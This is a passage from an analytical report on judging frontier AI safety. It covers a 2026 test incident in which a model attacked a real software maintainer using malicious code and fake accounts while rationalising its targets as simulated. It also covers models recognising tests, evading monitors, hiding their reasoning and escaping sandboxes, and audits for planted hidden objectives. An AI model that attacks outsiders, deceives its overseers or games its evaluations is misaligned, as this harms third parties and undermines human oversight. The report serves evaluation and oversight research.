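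The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can push a model towards satisfying whoever scores it, even if nobody trains it to deceive. It doesn't show how often a released model would behave as the tested models did, because the run left out the safety training that developers normally add, and the researchers themselves gave the models the conflicting beliefs.

### The attack on a software maintainer

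In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network with a real internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had enabled internet access deliberately, as it normally did in such tests at the time, and that Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off.

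In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get in through people unconnected to the challenge. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI reviewed 122 runs of the challenge by several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

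During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it really believed this, it was acting more like a player in a war game than a criminal. In August, UK AISI still couldn't be certain when the model had understood that its actions were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tried to find out by replaying the scenario for AISI. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work so that it can carry on from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue from each edited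 summary, with a program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it went on attacking anyway. With all 16 additions, it continued in all 25 runs, which puts its true rate of attack in that situation above about 89%, with 95% confidence. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

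A tester who had only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable would often have got the right answer but learned nothing useful about what the model would do. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, although its size depended on the wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all from Anthropic.

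Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers to that question, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. In 12% it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although the year was 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the model continue.

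The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Less capable Anthropic models made these errors less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training favoured whatever reasoning let a model finish its task, but their evidence for this is indirect, and they had no details of Mythos 5's training.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of the same confusion. Testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet, and the models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. These models had more reason to think their targets were simulated than Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, because testers had told them so. But Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic, too, found Mythos 5's reasoning biased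 towards treating its targets as simulated.

### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

To see whether the July attack was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and looked at the reasons the models gave when they did not try.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
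|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

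Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have attempted it. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low because the model wrote so much that it ran out of room before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

Anthropic's later models, such as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did much better than Mythos 5. They also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently tell whether Anthropic's training improved its models' behaviour or mainly improved their ability to spot this kind of test.

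A simple calculation shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of $n$ test runs and always behaves well in those. Only the other runs say anything about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If it has a perfect record, the upper limit on its failure rate in real use rises from about $3/n$ to

$$\frac{3}{(1-a)\,n}$$

The limit is 1% if the model recognised none of the 300 runs as tests, and 10% if it recognised 90% of them. Even the 10% limit is optimistic, because it holds only if the runs the model didn't recognise were otherwise typical. Models may most easily recognise the scenarios with the most blatant temptations, which are the ones testers most need to know about.

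The true value of $a$ is also hard to measure. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as a test of alignment 45% of the time, but it had raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs. It may have suspected a test during the task without writing that down, or the question may have given it the idea.

A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave unusually well, but it may behave unusually badly if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and its victims imaginary. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and every other model in under 10%. Astra's 32% figure may therefore be higher than it would be on the real internet, so Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main analysis of the July incident.

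The same excuse doesn't work well for Mythos 5. It seldom stated that its results were fabricated, and it more often described the online services it was using as real than as simulated.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' better behaviour. AISI's researchers don't rule out better training. The newer models gave the reasons for holding back that a well-trained model would give, but a model that recognised the test would have reason to give them too.

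### Visible reasoning as evidence

Nearly all these measurements of awareness come from the models' written chains of thought. Järviniemi and colleagues admit they can't easily verify this evidence, because it comes from the models under investigation, but they say they couldn't have understood the incident without it.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent may find none if the model has wrongly concluded that a real victim is imaginary. Anthropic concluded that in one of its own incidents, the system that reviews its models' records afterward would probably have raised no alarm, because Mythos 5's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

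The written reasoning may also become less complete. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from December 2026, found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. In simulated escape tests, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

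A related OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026), found that a model's ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If so, developers can't expect to solve the problem just by adjusting the later stages of training, since better pretrained models will tend to need written reasoning less. The finding also makes OpenAI's choice of perplexity as a yardstick look more sensible, because a measure of pretraining progress might give some warning before monitoring gets harder.

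Low figures for evaluation awareness are also harder to trust because a model can notice a test without writing that down. If the next model mentions being tested in 1% of runs instead of 20%, its developer may have made the tests more convincing, or the model may have stopped writing down what it noticed. A developer that trained a model not to mention tests would get the same low figure without improving the tests or the model.

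### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Testers can give a fictional company years of old emails, complete with spelling mistakes, and remove the conveniently placed password that appears only in tests. They can then ask a model to sort a mixture of test records and real ones. If it does no better than chance, the test is probably realistic enough for that model, though a more capable successor may notice something it missed.

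The most realistic test environment is the real world, where a model can harm outsiders. AISI's July test used the actual internet, and a stranger's software project came under attack as a result. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests. That is clearly the right decision, but every simulated website gives the model another chance to find a flaw. Simulations have so far not kept up with models' ability to detect them. The share of runs in which OpenAI's models declared their results fabricated rose from under 10% for GPT-5.5 to 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89% for GPT-6 Astra.

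Testers can partly avoid this problem by basing tests on real use. They might take 10,000 jobs that an earlier model did for the developer's own staff, give the new model the same files and requests, and simulate what happens next. Such tests include the tedious and muddled parts of ordinary work, which testers find hard to invent. In September 2026, OpenAI published a forecast of misaligned behaviour that used simulated deployment on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent.

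But past work contains few opportunities for disaster. If nobody has asked a model to manage a power station, records of real use can't show how it would manage one. Testers could add a rare temptation to a real job, but the addition might reveal to the model that it is being tested. Replayed work also becomes less representative as people trust new models with larger tasks.

Developers can also search their existing records for bad behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. After its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other activity, far more than any purpose-built test provides. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed one of the four because Anthropic hadn't realised that a set of tests had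 internet access, so the result depends on which records are searched as well as how many.

A more direct approach is to suppress the model's recognition of tests. Researchers look for a pattern of activity inside the model that appears when it recognises a test, weaken that pattern, and run the test again. They should also run the test with an unrelated pattern weakened by the same amount, because any interference might make the model behave worse. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs normally, 9% with its recognition suppressed, and 1% with the unrelated pattern weakened, then recognising the test was probably making it behave better. If weakening the unrelated pattern also produced 9%, the results would mostly show that interference damages the model.

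A result of 1% in all three conditions is the hardest to interpret. The model might behave well whether or not it recognises a test, or the researchers might have weakened the wrong pattern. To check, they could ask the model afterwards what the exercise was for. If it says the exercise was a test, the suppression didn't work. If it doesn't, they have better evidence of good behaviour than an ordinary pass would give, though that evidence is only as reliable as their understanding of what goes on inside the model.

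### How much a pass or a failure is worth

A model that attacks someone in a test has shown that it can, and that it will do so in at least one realistic set of circumstances. Evaluation awareness doesn't make this reassuring, because a model that attacks even when it suspects its alignment is being tested is unlikely to be safer when it suspects nothing.

The best objection is that a model may attack because it correctly believes the victim is simulated. Shooting enemies in a video game isn't murder, and GPT-6 Astra was right that its results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because models also mistake real situations for simulations. They cite a 0.76% rate of simulation awareness that OpenAI reported in its real internal traffic.

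Even this low rate matters, because real tasks greatly outnumber tests. Suppose a model does 10,000 real tasks for every 100 tests, and concludes that it is in a simulation in 0.76% of the real tasks and a quarter of the tests. It will reach that conclusion in 76 real tasks and 25 tests, so about three in four of those conclusions will be wrong. A model that is harmless only when it believes the people it could hurt are real would be dangerous in all 76 real tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore right to count the failure, although its rate in the simulation may be a poor estimate of its rate in real use.

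A pass is much weaker evidence. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe model would always pass their tests. A dangerous one would pass if it recognised them, which has probability $a$, and fail otherwise. After a pass, the probability that the model is safe is

$$\frac{1}{1+a}$$

If there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the tests, a pass raises the testers' confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 91%. If the chance is 80%, their confidence rises only to 56%. Running the same tests another thousand times wouldn't help, because a model that recognised them once would probably recognise them every time. A different kind of test might help, as would a good reason to think that the chance of recognition is small.

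How much this weakens a pass depends on what the test was for. When testers want to know what a model can do, they can use extra training and ample computing power to make sandbagging less likely, so a low score is still some evidence that the model lacks the ability. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls it a "significantly harder scientific problem" to find out whether a model actually will misbehave when it has the chance, and recognising the test weakens these results most. Tests for honest mistakes are affected least. The invoice agent might take more care if it knew it was being tested, but it still couldn't read a badly blurred account number.

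## Evidence from inside the model and from mathematical proof

A model that detects a test can change its behaviour, but it may have much less influence over what researchers find in its internal activity. Interpretability is the study of that activity. As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces thousands of numbers, called activations, that mean little individually. Researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite these activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. They then name each feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

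*White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with names such as "avoiding suspicion", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These names are interpretations. The "avoiding suspicion" feature might be active because the model is hiding something, reading a spy novel, or noticing that a user is hiding something. Finding the feature shows only that the model represents the concept, which is unsurprising after training on so much human writing.

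Researchers learn more by weakening a feature, as they do to suppress a model's recognition of tests. Suppose a model deletes the logs of its own work. If weakening the "avoiding suspicion" feature stops the deletion and weakening an unrelated feature doesn't, the first feature probably helped cause it. The model still might not have a goal of escaping oversight. It may have learned to tidy up after every job, with the feature active whenever it removes a trace of anything. To show that it does have the goal, researchers would have to find the same internal cause behind different actions that all reduce oversight, across many situations.

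A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds something. The autoencoder for Mythos Preview covered one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, in one snapshot of the model. A motive could depend on a layer that nobody examined, or on a combination of features that look harmless individually.

### Searching for a motive that researchers planted

To test how well auditors detect hidden motives, researchers need a model whose motive they already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic made one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained it to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. For example, the model had learned that these systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to admit what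 it was doing.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. This is good evidence that auditors need more than conversation with a model. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data, where documents described the flaws the model had learned to exploit.

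Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the tools separately and on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

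| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Invented user messages, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's answers, from many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing system, Petri | 30.9% |
| Internal steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

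The three best tools get the model to produce text in unusual ways, using a wide range of prompts written by a helper model, and don't look inside the model. Interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations.

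Some tools produced useful clues that the agent ignored or couldn't tell from noise. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable agent might get more out of the same tools. But even with the best tool, the agent missed the behaviour in 42% of runs, despite knowing there was something to find. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect, because training a model on one narrow subject can leave obvious traces in its activations. A motive that developed gradually over months of ordinary training might leave fewer.

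All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark couldn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) found that AI auditors rewarded for alarming findings learned to fabricate them. To prevent this, Rosu and Wang had to include harmless models in the training and have a judge compare pairs of investigations. Their best auditor, also based on Haiku 4.5, then matched the much larger Opus 4.6 and rarely raised a false alarm.

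### Internal evidence in a release document

Developers already cite evidence from inside a model when they release it. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic searched the model's activations for signs that it recognised tests without saying so, then suppressed that recognition to see whether its behaviour changed.

Anthropic also used interpretability in its release assessment of Mythos 5, the model that later attacked a software maintainer during UK AISI's test. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Behaviour alone could hardly have shown this awareness, since a model that deletes a database because it misunderstands an instruction does the same damage as one that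 understands it. Clearer instructions would help with the first model but probably not the second.

The finding counted against the model, but Anthropic still rated its overall behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than that of other developers' models. Interpretability was therefore more useful for explaining bad behaviour that testers had already seen than for ruling out bad behaviour they hadn't. A developer arguing that a model has no dangerous motive needs evidence that rules out unseen bad behaviour, and AuditBench's results suggest that current tools are nowhere near good enough to provide it.

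### Predicting what training will produce

Even a perfect audit would describe only the model it examined. Apollo Research wrote in its *Apollo Update May 2026* that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". A theory of training might tell us, if it could predict from a planned training run which traits the model would acquire. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) would require every frontier developer to claim that training did not give its model an incentive to subvert the people overseeing it, and such a theory could also support that claim.

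Most such theories treat training as a form of selection. Suppose that a model starts out thinking about how to please its grader in 2% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts score 0.6 on average and the others score 0.5. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their scores, the odds that an attempt includes such thinking after $n$ rounds are

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\left(\frac{0.6}{0.5}\right)^n$$

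After 22 rounds, more than half of the attempts include it, although nobody set out to reward it.

In practice, the model also gets better at the task without thinking about the grader, so the habit of thinking about the grader may lose its advantage before it spreads. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a simplified mathematical model to work out which happens first. A trick for solving chess puzzles is little use for filling in tax returns, but considering what the grader will reward may help with both. The essay therefore predicts that more varied training makes this habit, known as reward-seeking, more likely. In its simulations, reward-seeking could become dominant even if it was very rare at first, provided there were enough different tasks.

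That result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay acknowledges that other assumptions are unrealistic. For instance, the model treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help reward-seeking attempts at all.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, treats the subject more formally. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on real training pipelines. Like the essay, the framework predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that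 work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction is uncomfortable for developers, who vary the training tasks because they want skills that work everywhere.

A developer could use such measurements to find the cause of a bad trait. If most of the growth in cheating came from a few badly designed coding exercises, the developer could fix those exercises instead of training the finished model not to cheat. But someone first has to name the trait and recognise it in the model's attempts, which is fairly easy for cheating on a coding exercise but much harder for a motive the model conceals.

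It is harder still to forecast a trait before training begins. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) does this for a very simple trait, the length of a model's answers. Let $R$ be the reward, $z$ the amount of the trait in an answer, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\tau$ training time. If training changes the weights in whichever direction raises the average reward fastest, the trait initially changes at the rate

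$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[z]}{d\tau}=\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[z]\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[R]$$

The trait grows if the change in the weights that raises the reward also raises the trait. Similarly, when breeders select for one characteristic, others change with it. On mathematics problems and logic puzzles, the calculation predicted that answers would get longer, even though longer answers to the same question tended to score worse. When the researchers asked for direct answers of at most 32 tokens, it predicted that answers would get shorter, and by the fifth training step they had shrunk to 8 tokens.

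This forecast relies on the starting model alone, but it covers only the first few steps of training, and frontier training runs are vastly longer. Nobody has a measure of a model's loyalty as straightforward as counting tokens.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put simple agents through more than 100 training sequences and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features of the training tasks drove what the agents pursued in the new environments. Researchers can list everything that might stand out to an agent in a small simulated world, but they can't do that for a model trained on much of the internet and millions of tasks.

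The same kind of training may not have the same effect on two language models. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of OpenAI's o3 sided with their grader more as reinforcement learning went on. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. One small failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original finding, but a theory that could support a safety case would have to predict which of the two models would become a reward-seeker.

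### Proof relative to a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers need more than tests, and that dangerous AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Their example is bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. The guarantee for AI would have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world behaves as the model describes, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least sets a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

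A proof of this kind could rule out failures that testing misses, because it covers every input the world model allows, including ones no tester thought of, and holds whether or not the system recognises a test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could hide a backdoor in a model so well that no practical amount of testing would reveal it. If a proof covered all the model's possible actions, the backdoor couldn't cause a violation of the specification.

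Suppose an AI system designs a program to operate the gate of a small dam. The specification is that the reservoir must never rise more than 100 cm above its normal level, because the dam would then overflow. According to the world model, streams raise the water by at most 3 cm an hour, and an open gate lowers it by 5 cm an hour. Once an hour, the program opens the gate if the water is above 95 cm and closes it otherwise. Let $x$ be the level at the start of an hour and $x'$ the level at the end. If the water starts no higher than 98 cm, then

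$$x\le 95 \;\Rightarrow\; x'\le 95+3=98$$

$$95<x\le 98 \;\Rightarrow\; x'\le 98+3-5=96$$

Either way, the water is still no higher than 98 cm when the next hour begins, so the same reasoning applies to every later hour, and the dam never overflows. The proof is valid, and a computer could check it in a fraction of a second.

One night the gate opens fully without warning, and the flood drowns a family camping by the river below. The program did exactly what its designers had proved it would do, but they had forgotten to include the river in the specification.

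They could add a second requirement, that the gate never release enough water to lower the reservoir by more than 2 cm an hour. No program can then meet both requirements. If the streams keep raising the water by 3 cm an hour, the reservoir will rise by 1 cm an hour even with the gate open as far as the rule allows, and the dam will eventually overflow. The proof lets people learn this before the storm, but they still have to decide whether to raise the dam, ban camping or accept some danger to campers. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

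The world model could also be wrong. If a storm raises the water by 6 cm an hour, the water can overflow the dam even with the gate fully open. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want world models to err on the side of caution and to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. That is feasible for a reservoir but much harder for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because someone would have to model how those people might react.

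### Why better provers don't solve the whole problem

Proofs used to take a great deal of labor. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent roughly 20 person-years proving that fewer than 10,000 lines of code met their specification. AI is quickly removing this obstacle. In July 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle system solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer checked. AI systems have since moved on to research problems. Clark reports that a system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which dates from 2008 and concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. AI now also produces machine-checked proofs of major theorems.

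These advances make the verifier much more practical, especially for ordinary software, but they help less with the other two parts of the proposal. Mathematicians usually agree on how to state a famous conjecture long before anyone proves it, and the statement often fits on a page. Nobody has a comparable statement of "this system will not harm people". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or defining harm for a particular setting.

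AI could also help to write specifications and world models. For example, it might have asked the dam's designers whether anyone camps by the river. But a checker can confirm only that a proof follows from its assumptions, not that the assumptions include everything people care about. If an untrusted AI system wrote both the specification and the program, it could leave the harm it intended to cause out of the specification. People would need another way to review the specification, such as having independent experts and the people at risk look for omissions.

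Frontier models are also harder to prove things about than seL4 was. Engineers wrote seL4 with proof in mind, whereas a large neural network comes from training and may have no simple property that would guarantee good behaviour. One way round this is to prove something about what the model produces. In the dam example, the designers can verify the program without understanding the AI system that wrote it, but they must also make sure that nothing else the system does can affect the gate.

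### The argument that control is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, of which a journal published a version in 2021, argue that no amount of progress will be enough. They start from Alan Turing's result about the halting problem. No program can tell, for every other program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program existed, someone could write another one that asks it "will I stop?" and then does the opposite. Their argument proceeds as follows:

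1. Suppose there were a program, Harm, that could always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and, if $T$ stops, carries out some harmful action.
3. The new program harms people if and only if $T$ stops.
4. Harm's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether $T$ stops.
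5. This would work for every $T$ and $I$, which Turing showed to be impossible. So Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act the rest of the time. They assume it can run any program a computer can run and has at least one way to harm people. They conclude that containment is impossible because a perfect strategy would have to decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people, and no algorithm can do that.

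The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, as the dam's designers did for their specification. Engineers can choose a design because they can prove it has the property they need, and refuse to run anything they can't prove safe. Their checker would reject many harmless programs, including the one in step 2 whenever nobody could work out whether $T$ stops. It would then fail to contain anything by the strict definition, which requires allowing every harmless action. But people routinely accept such rejections elsewhere. A building inspector who can't tell whether a balcony will hold is supposed to refuse permission, even though some rejected balconies would have been fine.

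The busy beaver, one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples, helps show the difference. It is the program of a given size, for a very simple kind of computer, that writes the most symbols before stopping. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, the best known candidate with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 rivals of the same size were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases and produced a computer-checked proof that the candidate was the winner. The general problem remains unsolvable, but people solved this part of it by working on particular programs.

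Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that verification methods are useless for a superintelligence, because people would want it to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, with the state of the whole world as its input.

A system does get harder to verify as people give it broader tasks and more freedom, but this difficulty is practical and doesn't follow from the halting problem. A superintelligence could work on an epidemic by designing a vaccine that people then test in the usual way. It could also submit a proof with each program it writes. A simple checker can always determine whether a proof is valid, even if no program could find one in every case.

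The remaining danger is that a superintelligence would be extremely good at finding programs that meet the specification and still do harm. An engineer might overlook the campers, but a hostile system could search billions of valid designs for one that floods the valley. The designers would have to write a specification with no gap the system could find, or limit the system to jobs whose possible harms they could list.

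## Developers and outside assessors as judges

Even with a computer-checked proof, someone has to decide whether its assumptions are good enough, and tests and safety cases require much more judgement. Suppose a developer halted a training run after a security breach and now wants to restart it. A good judge of that request would have five qualities. Competence is the ability to understand the evidence and notice what is missing. Access is the ability to see that evidence, including what the developer would rather keep private. Independence means having nothing to gain from either answer. Authority to refuse is the power to keep the run halted whatever the developer wants. Legitimacy means that the people who would suffer from a mistake have good reason to accept the judge's right to decide.

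Competence, independence and legitimacy often conflict. Most people who know how to train a frontier model work, or have worked, for a company that trains them, so competent judges tend to be less independent. A parliament has more legitimacy than any company, but few of its members could find the weak step in a safety case.

Access is the biggest problem, because outsiders usually get it only if the developer agrees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The reviewers worked from the report alone, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes and kept all its conclusions. But even if a company never uses its veto, an assessor who wants access again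 has a reason to be tactful.

### Testing whether the judge understands

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes testing decision-makers' competence, which people usually infer from job titles. Stephen Barrett also led the outside review of DeepMind's safety case. The paper notes that a good safety case used to show that somebody understood the system, because nobody could write one otherwise. This no longer follows if an AI model can write a fluent case that no person has thought through, or if reviewers have too little time to read it properly.

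Under the proposal, the decision-maker signs a statement that they understand enough to make the decision, and backs it with evidence. They have to understand the argument that the system is safe, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and the reasons the decision is framed as it is. They should be able to explain each of these, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it, and revise their view when something changes, which makes 20 combinations to test. A chief executive who wants to restart a training run might have to predict what would happen if the monitoring software crashed at three in the morning, or identify the weakest assumption in the safety case. In the statement, the decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and whether each gap matters.

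Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They devised suitable tests, but nobody has taken them yet, so it's unknown whether people who do well on them make better decisions. The exercise was still useful, because trying to show sufficient understanding led the team to change the system, the safety argument and the decision. But passing such a test wouldn't make anyone independent, since an executive might understand a risk perfectly and accept it because the company profits.

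### The case for letting developers judge themselves

The developer's staff know a model best. They watched it throughout training, and they know which results surprised them and which safeguards they patched in a hurry. An outsider who spends a month reading documents may never think to ask about these things.

Developers can also act more quickly than an outside committee, which would need time to arrange a meeting. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), from 7 August, reports that after a few days of tests on its unreleased Astra model, the company concluded "last night" that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Under monitoring rules that OpenAI described later that month, staff who receive a highest-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should otherwise pause the activity.

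The third argument is that a company which alone decides to release a model can't blame anyone else if the model does harm. If it needs an assessor's approval, its managers may start to treat safety as the assessor's job, as people did with the Nimrod's safety case.

The trouble is that a developer receives much of the benefit of going ahead but bears only a small part of the possible harm. Suppose that releasing a model now, without another year of study, would earn its developer an extra $20 billion. In a catastrophe the developer would lose everything it has, say $500 billion. If it considers only its own money, it will release the model whenever the probability of catastrophe is below

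$$\frac{20}{500} = 4\%$$

Society as a whole might gain $40 billion from the early release but lose $10 trillion in the catastrophe. Its limit would be

$$\frac{40}{10{,}000} = 0.4\%$$

Even if everyone honestly agrees that the probability is 2%, the developer will release the model while society would be better off waiting. Real executives care about more than money, which narrows the gap, but the prospect of $20 billion may make them more willing to believe an estimate of 0.2%.

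The need for speed is a much better reason to let developers stop a run than to let them restart one. A mistaken pause wastes the developer's time and money, so it makes sense to let its own staff order one within minutes. Once a run has stopped, there is usually time for someone else to look at the evidence before it resumes.

### OpenAI's decisions to pause and resume

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show a developer judging itself under pressure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives no vote to anyone outside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them.

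In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each one to decide which could safely resume. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

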